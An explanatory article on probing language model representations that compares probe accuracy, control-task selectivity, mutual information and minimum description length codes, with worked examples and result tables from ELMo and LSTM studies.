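# Description length and mutual information as measures of what a representation encodes

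## What a probe measures and why accuracy is not enough

Researchers use two quantities from information theory, description length and mutual information, to measure how much one can learn about a property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the vectors inside a neural network. An older measure is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the vectors. Researchers began using the two newer measures around 2020, after finding problems with probe accuracy. The description length of a set of labels is the number of bits needed to send them to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the classifier. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about a label from knowing the vector, with no limit on computation. A third quantity, usable information, measures this reduction when the predictor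 must come from a fixed, limited set.

### Representations and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every word, often hundreds or thousands long, called the word's representation at that layer. In ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 used in much of the early research, a word's representation depends on the sentence around it, so "love" has different representations in "love is blind" and "they love music".

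The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. To find out whether a vector encodes a property, researchers start from a text in which people have marked that property by hand. For English parts of speech the usual choice is the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with 45 tags such as singular noun, plural noun and past-tense verb. They run the network over the sentences and store each word's vector next to its tag, which gives n pairs of a representation r and a label y. The network's weights do not change after this point, and for that reason the literature speaks of "frozen" representations. The researchers then fit a classifier to the pairs. The simplest is a linear probe:

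q(y | r) = softmax(W r + b)

The matrix W and the constant vector b turn the representation into one score for each of the K labels, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct labels high probability. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the representation and the scores, so it can fit more complicated rules. The probe family V is the set of functions that training can produce, such as all linear classifiers. The last step is to run the probe on sentences outside its training set and count how often its most probable label is correct.

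Researchers still use the method routinely. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave images to three models that accept both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the models' hidden states recovered the objects' colour, size and material with near-perfect accuracy, even when the question had not mentioned those attributes. Only the object's position in the image was harder to recover. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that researchers treat the accuracy of such a classifier as a proxy for how accessible the information is in the representation.

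A high score on new sentences shows that the vector contains something correlated with the label, because the probe has no other input. But it doesn't show how much of the score is due to the network that produced the vector. A probe with many parameters, fitted to hundreds of thousands of labelled words, can learn much of the task itself, and the words alone are often enough to predict the label. On the Penn Treebank, a program that gives each word its most frequent tag and ignores the sentence is right about 90% of the time, so differences between representations show up only in the remaining ten points.

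### Probes on untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares what LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and carry a running state forward, learn from different training tasks. Zhang and Bowman trained some LSTMs on language modelling, some on English-German translation and some on two further tasks, then fitted MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to the resulting vectors. Their baseline was an untrained LSTM whose weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.

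With all the labelled data, the probe on the best trained network reached 97.0% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, and the probe on the random network reached 93.8%. The gap widened to about eight points on a harder task with 1,327 possible tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman then refitted the probes on 10% and on 1% of the labelled sentences.

| Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
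|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained LSTM | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Most frequent tag of each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

The trained network lost about two points. The random network lost nineteen, which put it below the program that ignores context. The vectors were the same in every column, so the gap between the two networks grew from 3 points to 20 only because the experimenter changed how much data the probe received.

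Zhang and Bowman attributed the untrained network's tagging accuracy to memorisation. A random LSTM scrambles the words it has read without erasing them, so a probe trained on enough examples can identify a word together with its neighbours and output the tag that went with that combination. They tested this by training probes to identify a word a few positions away from the current one, and the untrained network beat every trained network. The trained networks preserved the identity of nearby words less well but were still better for tagging, which is good evidence that their tagging advantage came from something other than memorised word combinations.

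Comparison with a random network has since become a standard check. For example, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares a probe on a frozen, pretrained transformer with a probe on a transformer that has the same architecture but random weights. The two probes have the same number of trainable parameters, so any gap in their performance comes from the pretrained weights.

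*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The test fits the same kind of probe to the real network and to 100 copies with fresh random weights. Its p-value is (1 + m)/101, where m is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. *The Dead Salmons* cautions that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is already available in the vectors that enter the first layer, and it survives a pass through layers with random weights.

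### Control tasks and selectivity

A random-network baseline applies the same probe to the representations of an untrained network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead kept the trained representation and used labels with no linguistic content. They asked whether a high score reflects structure in the representation or a probe that has simply learned the task.

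They distinguish a word type, an entry in the vocabulary, from a word token, one occurrence of it in a text. For every word type they draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tag frequencies of the real corpus so that the overall mix of labels stays about the same. Every token of that type then gets that tag, whatever the sentence. If "cat" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" in the training and test data is labelled a past-tense verb. The resulting control task has the same inputs and set of labels as the real task, but no grammatical regularity connects the inputs to the labels. A probe can succeed only by recovering the identity of the word from the vector and memorising the tag for each word separately.

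Fixing the tag for each word type makes the task learnable. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new tag for every token, no probe could have done better than chance on new text. With one tag per type, a perfect memoriser correctly tags every test word that occurred in the training data and performs at chance on the rest.

The same method works for other tasks with some adjustment. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically, so the possible answers change with the length of the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules for choosing the answer: the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last word.

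The selectivity of a probe is the difference between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang measured it for probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
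| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are within 0.3 points of each other on the real task but differ by almost 29 points on random tags. An MLP of the usual size gets 92.8% on the random tags, so its 97.3% on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

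Selectivity can also change the ranking of representations. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second layer, and 96.3% on an untrained network running on top of ELMo's input vectors. The second layer's accuracy was barely above the untrained network's, but its selectivity was the highest of the three, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which helps with tagging and is easier to recover close to the input. Word identity is less available on the second layer, so a probe with similar accuracy has to use other information.

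Accuracy showed little of this until researchers limited the probe. Zhang and Bowman cut its training data to 1%, and Hewitt and Liang tried six kinds of restriction. For part of speech, shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units and training on fewer sentences both worked well. A penalty on large weights also helped if its strength was well chosen. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time but did not reliably help.

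No principle determines how small the probe or its training set should be, so a researcher can try several settings and pick the one that gives the clearest difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) starts from this weakness and reports that description length separates real labels from control labels without such tuning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) rejects the premise that a good probe should be bad at memorising.

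Control tasks are still used, and newer ones target shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control task gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position no longer helps. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers under study had positive selectivity. It averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on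 how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still recommend that every probing study report a control-task baseline.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the probe was. A correct label counts the same whether the probe gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Information-theoretic measures use these probabilities and are expressed in bits.

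The entropy of a label Y is the average number of bits it takes to state its value, using the best possible code:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the K labels. If all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two labels and about 5.5 bits for 45. Uneven label frequencies lower the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues estimate 3.61 bits for English text with a coarser set of 16 tags, where the maximum is 4 bits.

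The conditional entropy is the average number of bits still necessary once the representation R is known. With E for the average over pairs (r, y) from the true distribution p, it is

H(Y | R) = −E[log₂ p(y | r)]

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(y | r). A probe supplies its own estimate, q(y | r). The cross-entropy is the average number of bits when the code uses the probe's probabilities in place of the true ones:

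H_q(Y | R) = −E[log₂ q(y | r)]

Averaging −log₂ q(y | r) over n test examples gives an estimate of the probe's cross-entropy, which is also what training a probe normally minimises. Most software uses natural logarithms and so reports cross-entropy in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the number of extra bits one pays for using the distribution q when the true distribution is p:

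KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Writing log₂ q as log₂ p minus log₂ (p/q) inside the cross-entropy splits it into two parts:

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y | R) + E[KL(p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r))]

The cross-entropy a researcher measures is the sum of the conditional entropy, which depends only on the representation and the label, and the KL term, which comes from the probe's imperfect fit. The measurement alone does not separate the two.

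The mutual information between the label and the representation is the drop in entropy that the representation brings:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The mutual information between the label and the vector is the KL divergence between their joint distribution p(y, r) and the product p(y) p(r), which is the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is therefore zero exactly when they are independent, and it cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y).

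One theorem about it matters a great deal for probing. The data-processing inequality holds that for any function c,

I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; c(R))

Computation on a variable can lose information about a label and can never add any.

### A worked example

Take the word "love", which can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. Suppose that the two are equally common, so that H(Y) = 1 bit. Suppose also that the representation takes one of two values, one for noun and one for verb, and that each is correct 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

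H(Y | R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. An accuracy of 90% thus corresponds to little more than half of the one bit there is to know.

An overconfident probe might pick the right label as often as possible but always give its choice a probability of 99%. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.99 − 0.1 log₂ 0.01, or 0.677 bits. Of these, 0.469 bits are the uncertainty about the label that remains given the representation, and 0.208 bits are the KL penalty for the probe's overconfidence.

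Two representations can also allow the same probe accuracy but carry different amounts of information. Suppose a vector identifies the part of speech with certainty in 80% of cases and is blank in the other 20%. Guessing on the blanks is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy is again 90%. The remaining uncertainty is one bit in a fifth of the cases, or 0.2 bits on average, and the mutual information is 0.8 bits.

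### Presence, ease of extraction and use

The word "encodes" in a probing study can mean that the information is present in the representation, that it is easy to extract, or that the network uses it.

Mutual information is the natural measure of how much information a representation contains about a property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as what an arbitrarily powerful probe would measure. It doesn't depend on whether nouns and verbs can be separated by a straight line or only by a function that nobody could find in practice.

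A representation can contain information that is hard to extract. The random LSTM is the clearest example. Its vectors contained the clues to a word's tag, since a probe trained on all the data reached 93.8% accuracy, but extracting them took far more labelled examples. Ease of extraction is hard to quantify. Pimentel and colleagues point out that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent very complicated functions if the layer is wide enough. Description length and usable information are two attempts to quantify ease of extraction.

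Whether the network uses the information is a question about cause and effect. A vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, for instance, they fit a linear probe, take the direction w along which it separates the labels, and remove that direction from the representation:

r′ = r − (r·w / ‖w‖²) w

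They then let the network continue from r′ and see whether its output gets worse. But Barez and colleagues note that a network whose output does not change may still use the property through a redundant copy elsewhere, and that removing the property may also damage other information. Results from such experiments are mixed. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes one intervention study that concluded that probes can find features the network uses, and another that concluded that they do not always do so. Accuracy, description length and mutual information are all computed from pairs of a representation and a label, and those pairs do not show what the later layers did with the representation.

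## The description length of labels given a representation

Voita and Titov measure a number of bits instead of a probe's accuracy. In their set-up, Alice has the representations r₁, …, rₙ of n words and their labels y₁, …, yₙ, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels without errors in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is the codelength, or description length, of the labels given the representations. If the representations and labels are related in some regular way, Alice and Bob can use that regularity to shorten the message.

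Voita and Titov never build the message. They compute its length from the probabilities that a probe gives to the correct labels.

### Sending labels with an agreed probe

Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe p. Alice can use short codewords for labels that the probe considers likely and longer ones for the rest. A label to which the probe assigns probability q takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and about 6.6 bits for 1%.

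The logarithm comes from a limit on how many short codewords there can be. Bob receives one unbroken stream of bits, and to know where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the beginning of another. A codeword of length ℓ therefore uses up a fraction 2^−ℓ of all possible bit strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Choosing codeword lengths thus amounts to choosing probabilities. The ideal length is rarely a whole number, but if Alice encodes the whole sequence at once, rounding costs at most one bit in total. The codelength with an agreed probe is

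L_p(y₁…yₙ | r₁…rₙ) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n labels. This is n times the probe's average cross-entropy on those labels, so when training lowers the cross-entropy it also shortens the message.

Without a probe, Alice can use a uniform code, which treats all labels as equally likely and takes n log₂ K bits. The training part of the Penn Treebank has 950,028 labelled words and 45 tags, so its uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits. If Alice and Bob know how frequent each label is, they can use a code that takes about n H(Y) bits. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the actual codelength and report the ratio as the compression.

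### Why the probe has a cost

Bob cannot train the probe himself, because he has no labels. If the bits needed to give him the probe were not counted, Alice could choose a function that maps every representation in the dataset to its correct label with probability 1. Sending the labels would then take no bits, since the function would already contain all the information about them. An MLP that memorises the random tags of a control task comes close to being such a function. The codelength therefore has to include the bits that Bob needs to obtain the probe.

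Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the minimum description length principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, which introduced the name and proposed that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied several codes from this tradition to image classifiers, and Voita and Titov use two of these codes for probes.

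When the total includes the bits needed to describe the model, no method can compress pure noise. Blier and Ollivier prove that, for n labels drawn uniformly at random from K classes, any code takes at least n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits with probability at least 1 − 2^−δ. This holds because there are Kⁿ possible label sequences but fewer than 2^m bit strings shorter than m bits, so only a small fraction of the sequences can have a short description. For 1,000 labels with four classes, the uniform code takes 2,000 bits, and the chance that any code takes fewer than 1,989 bits is less than one in a thousand. A large network can still reach 100% training accuracy on random labels, but describing the network then takes about as many bits as sending the labels.

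The labels of a control task are not completely random, because every occurrence of a word type has the same tag. A code can compress them, but only after Alice has sent Bob the random tag for each word type in some form.

### The two-part code

The most direct way to pay for the probe is to send its weights first and the labels afterwards. With θ for the full set of weights, the two-part codelength is

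L_two-part = L_param(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)

Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits, which makes the code too long to be useful for neural networks. Voita and Titov's default probe has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs, or about 2.07 million weights. Encoding them would take about 66 million bits, almost 13 times the length of the uniform code for the whole training set.

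Most of those bits are unnecessary, because the predictions hardly change if Alice rounds the weights. She and Bob can agree on a precision ε and a prior α, a probability density that describes which weights they expect before seeing any labels. Rounding a weight θ to precision ε places it in a small interval with a prior probability of about α(θ)ε, so the weight takes −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits. If the prior is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 1 takes 5.4 bits at a precision of 0.1 and 8.7 bits at 0.01.

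Coarsely rounded weights take fewer bits to describe, but the labels then take more, because a probe with rounded weights predicts less well. Using the same precision for all two million weights is a poor compromise, because some affect the predictions much more than others.

### The variational code

In the variational code, training chooses a precision for each weight. It produces a distribution β over the weights instead of one best value, usually with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight. Alice draws a set of weights at random from β and sends that. The codelength is

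L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E_θ∼β[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)]

The KL divergence from the prior is the code length of the model. The other term is the code length of the labels, averaged over the weights Alice might draw. Training minimises the sum of the two. This sum is the negative of the evidence lower bound from Bayesian statistics (up to the choice of logarithm), so researchers can use existing software for variational inference.

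For a weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior N(0, 1), the cost is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.31 nats, or 3.3 bits, to send. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it takes only 1.2 bits. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 takes 0 bits, because its distribution is the prior and Bob could have drawn the value himself.

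Adding noise to a weight reduces the bits needed to describe it, but also makes the probe's predictions less reliable. If the weight matters for the labels, the extra bits needed to encode them soon exceed the bits saved on the weight, and training keeps the weight precise. If the weight does not matter, training lets its standard deviation grow towards that of the prior. The idea goes back to *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993), which added Gaussian noise to a network's weights to control how much information each one held.

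It may seem odd that a random draw costs only 3.3 bits when writing it down takes many more. The explanation is an argument known as "bits back", which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp. Suppose that Alice also has to send Bob something unrelated, such as a compressed photograph, whose bits look random. Lecture notes by Bamler, from a course on data compression at the University of Tübingen, describe the encoding in three steps, which here become:

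1. Alice takes some bits of the photograph and uses them as her source of randomness for drawing the weights θ from β.
2. She encodes the labels with the probe that has those weights.
3. She encodes the weights with the prior α.

Bob decodes the weights with the prior and then the labels with the probe. He now has the complete training data, so he can repeat Alice's training to obtain β. From β and θ, he can recover the bits of the photograph that Alice used to draw the weights. Alice no longer has to send those bits separately, so she can subtract them from the length of the message.

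If Alice writes the weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 to 20 binary places, encoding it with the prior takes 22.05 bits on average. Bob recovers 18.73 bits of the photograph, which leaves a net description length of about 3.3 bits. With 30 binary places, the encoding length and the number of recovered bits both rise by 10, so the net description length stays the same.

The rounded weights of the two-part code fit the same scheme. Valpola (2000) points out that coding with a fixed precision is the special case in which β is uniform over an interval as wide as the precision. For an interval of width 0.1 around 1, the KL divergence from N(0, 1) is again 5.4 bits. *Minimal Random Code Learning* presents a practical scheme for compressing networks that sends a random draw of the weights in about as many bits as the KL divergence.

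The variational code can still be longer than necessary. It is shortest when β is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the weights given the prior and all the labels. Nobody can compute this posterior for a network of realistic size, and an approximation that treats the weights as independent adds KL(β ‖ posterior) to the codelength. A long variational code may therefore be due to a bad approximation, even if the labels follow the representation quite regularly.

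### A prior that prunes the probe

Voita and Titov replace the prior N(0, 1) with one from Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*. It is designed to remove whole units from a network. Each unit i has a scale zᵢ, and the prior for every weight wᵢⱼ that leads from this unit to the next layer is

wᵢⱼ ∼ N(0, zᵢ²)

When zᵢ is close to zero, so are all of these weights. The scale has its own prior, with a density proportional to 1/|zᵢ|. This prior favours scales near zero but still allows large ones, so a useful unit can keep large weights.

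Training gives each scale a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ, and the number of bits needed to encode the scale depends only on the ratio aᵢ = sᵢ²/mᵢ². In the approximation that Louizos and colleagues use, a scale takes about 4.2 bits if its noise is a tenth of its mean, and less than 0.1 bits if its noise is three times its mean. If a unit does not help predict the labels, training can therefore reduce the description length by increasing the noise until the unit transmits almost nothing. The unit's individual weights also return to their prior, where encoding them takes no bits. At the end, the method deletes every unit for which log aᵢ exceeds a threshold.

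The KL term, in bits, and the number of units that remain both indicate how complicated the probe had to be. Training determines the probe's size here, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes by hand.

The density 1/|z| does not integrate to 1, so it is not a proper probability distribution, and the KL divergence from it is defined only up to a constant for each unit. The usual approximation sets this constant so that the divergence is zero for a completely noisy scale. The constants cancel when comparing two probes that started with the same architecture, so such comparisons are more reliable than the absolute number of bits.

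### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights. Grünwald and Roos trace it to papers by Rissanen and by Dawid from 1984. It relies on the fact that Bob can train a probe on the labels he has already received. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, the training algorithm, a random seed and the block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. They then proceed as follows:

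1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these t₁ labels and their representations. Because they use the same algorithm and seed, they get identical weights θ₁.
3. Alice encodes the labels from t₁ + 1 to t₂ with this probe, and Bob decodes them.
4. Both train a new probe on all t₂ labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
5. They repeat this until Bob has all n labels.

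The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p_θᵢ(yⱼ | rⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the labels in the block from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first ends at 0.1% of the data, and each later one ends at about twice the previous point, so the last three boundaries are 25, 50 and 100%. The code needs ten trained probes, and the last of them learns from half of the labels and encodes the other half. On the Penn Treebank, the first block has about 950 labels and takes about 5,200 bits to encode. If the probe and the dataset are small, one can also retrain after every label. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* to evaluate methods that score how much each input word contributed to a model's answer. They use a handful of these scores to predict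 whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory, and report the result in bits per label. They also report mutual information, but note that it has no penalty for complexity and is prone to overfitting.

As an example, take 1,000 labels with K = 4 and blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block costs 100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits for any representation. Suppose that probes on representation A learn quickly and probes on representation B learn slowly:

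| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.9 | 540 |
| All | | | 780 | | 1,200 |

The uniform code takes 2,000 bits, so the compression is 2.6 for A and 1.7 for B.

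A probe in this scheme never encodes a label that it has already trained on, so memorising old labels shortens the message only if it helps predict new ones. Overfitting in the early blocks can make the code longer than the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier observed this with a large image classifier. After 1,000 images it encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, but its total code length became shorter only after 5,000. They call this problem "catch-up" and reduce it by letting Alice and Bob switch between several models during the transmission.

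The order of the examples also affects the codelength. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that random shuffling adds variance but leaves the expected codelength unchanged. They recommend using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders.

The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. The variational code requires a Bayesian probe and a different loss function, but it also yields the pruned architecture. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results for linguistic probes. However, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code for the CIFAR-10 images was about twice as long as their online code.

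### The learning curve and the cost of the model

A learning curve shows how well a probe predicts new labels as the number of training examples grows. If the vertical axis is cross-entropy in bits, the online codelength is the area under the curve from zero to n examples, with the smooth curve replaced by a step for each block of examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) use this picture to compare measures in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. An ordinary probing experiment reports only the curve's height at one point, the size of its training set. When Zhang and Bowman cut the training data to 1%, they moved to an earlier point on the same curve.

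The variational code separates the cost of the model from the cost of the labels by definition. For the online code, Voita and Titov recover the split by training one more probe on all n labels and computing its cross-entropy on them. This is what the labels would cost if Bob already had the final probe, and the rest of the codelength is the implied cost of the model:

model cost = L_online − L_final

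In the example, suppose the final probe for each representation needs 0.45 bits per label, or 450 bits in total. The implied description length of the model is then 780 − 450 = 330 bits for A and 1,200 − 450 = 750 bits for B. A researcher who looked only at the final probes would see no difference between A and B.

Most of A's model description length comes from the early labels. The first 100 labels contribute 155 bits above the final level of 0.45, the next two blocks contribute 75 and 70 bits, and the last block contributes 30. For B, the last block contributes 270 bits, because a probe trained on 400 examples is still far from its final performance. The model description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also describes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, accordingly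 call a rule simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

They also split the cross-entropy into its two parts, so that for a probe p the expected total is

model cost + n H(Y | R) + n E[KL(p_true ‖ p)]

The middle term is the same for every probe. A more complicated probe takes more bits to describe, but it reduces the KL term for every label. If it needs 300 extra bits and saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives a shorter total description when there are more than 3,000 labels. Marty and colleagues used this calculation to predict how much data an image classifier would need before it switched from one feature of the images to another. Their predictions correlated with the actual switching points at 0.976. This is good evidence that the area measures something real about learning, although they tested whole networks on altered images of digits rather than probes on frozen representations.

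It is less obvious that the area is a description length, since every bit of the online code encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the difference is the information that the trained weights contain about the labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of this claim. Write r and y for all n representations and labels. By Bayes' rule,

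p(θ | r, y) / p(θ | r) = p(y | r, θ) / p(y | r)

Here p(y | r, θ) is the probability that the training labels were y, given that training ended with the weights θ. It differs from p_θ(y | r), the probability that the trained probe itself gives to those labels. If p_θ(y | r) is at least as large as p(y | r, θ), then taking logarithms and averaging gives

E[L_online − L_final] ≥ I(θ; y | r) + E[KL(p ‖ p_online)]

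The first term on the right is the average information that the weights carry about the labels. The second is the number of bits lost because the online predictions differ from the true probabilities. Neither can be negative, so the implied model cost is on average an upper bound on the information in the weights. It usually overestimates this information because it also includes the second term.

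The condition on p_θ(y | r) is plausible when the probe fits its training labels well and many other label sequences would have led to the same weights. It fails when the probe underfits. For three of the 99 image classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, the implied description length was negative, which is impossible, and all three had a training accuracy below 25%. The condition also fails when the weights almost determine the labels. Control tasks reward this kind of memorisation, so the bound is probably least reliable on them.

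Donoway and colleagues instead subtract n times the final model's loss on new examples. The difference matters most for memorised labels. With completely random labels, the online code is about as long as the uniform code, but a large probe can learn the training labels until L_final is almost zero. Voita and Titov's formula then gives a model cost of nearly n log₂ K bits. Donoway and colleagues' measure is close to zero, because nothing in the weights helps with new examples. Their measure includes only the part of what the probe learned that generalises, while Voita and Titov's includes everything the probe had to learn to fit its data.

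### The limit set by mutual information

However good the probe, the representation limits how short the message can be. Any code for the labels corresponds to some assignment of probabilities to label sequences, and its expected length is a cross-entropy, which cannot be lower than the conditional entropy. If the n pairs of representations and labels are independent draws from the true distribution, the expected codelength is therefore at least n H(Y | R). Subtracting the codelength per label from H(Y) gives

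H(Y) − E[L]/n ≤ H(Y) − H(Y | R) = I(Y; R)

On average, no code can save more bits per label than the mutual information between label and representation. Any bits the probe adds to the codelength reduce the saving further. In the example, if the four labels are equally common and the codelengths are typical, A saves 2 − 0.78 = 1.22 bits per label and B saves 0.8 bits. These savings estimate the mutual information from below.

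High mutual information does not guarantee a short code, because mutual information does not depend on how many examples a probe needs to learn to predict the label. If the final probes for A and B also needed 0.45 bits per label on new text, both representations would have at least 1.55 bits of mutual information with the label, but B's message would still be 420 bits longer than A's.

Whitney and colleagues give a more extreme example. Each representation is a string of 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain hidden positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The representation determines the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common labels. But until Bob has seen about 100 examples, both values of the next label are usually consistent with what he knows, and each label takes a full bit to send. After that he can solve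 a system of linear equations for the hidden positions, and further labels take no bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of positions, so identifying the right one takes 100 bits, the same number he has received.

By contrast, a representation that copies the label with a 10% chance of error has only 0.53 bits of mutual information with the label, as in the earlier example of "love". But a probe can use the copy almost immediately, so encoding 100 labels takes about 47 bits instead of 100. For datasets much larger than 100 labels, the random bit strings give the shorter code.

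Limited computation can also prevent a probe from using the information in a representation. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the plan it describes. A probe that cannot break the encryption will not shorten Alice's message, no matter how many examples it receives.

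## Where codelength and accuracy disagree, and what codelength depends on

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. ELMo computes three vectors for each word, one per layer. The layer 0 vector is the same in every sentence, while the vectors from layers 1 and 2 depend on the context. The default probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a size at which Hewitt and Liang had found low selectivity.

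### Real tags and random tags

Each table cell gives the result for the real tags first, then the control task. Codelengths are in kilobits (kbits), or thousands of bits, and cover all 950,028 training labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

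On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the online code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. On layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, yet the random tags take 302 kbits to send and the real tags take 173.

The difference comes from how the probe reaches its accuracy. Words with similar vectors tend to have the same part of speech, so a probe trained on some nouns can recognise others. In the control task, it has to learn each word's label separately. By the time it has done so, Alice has already sent many labels that each took many bits.

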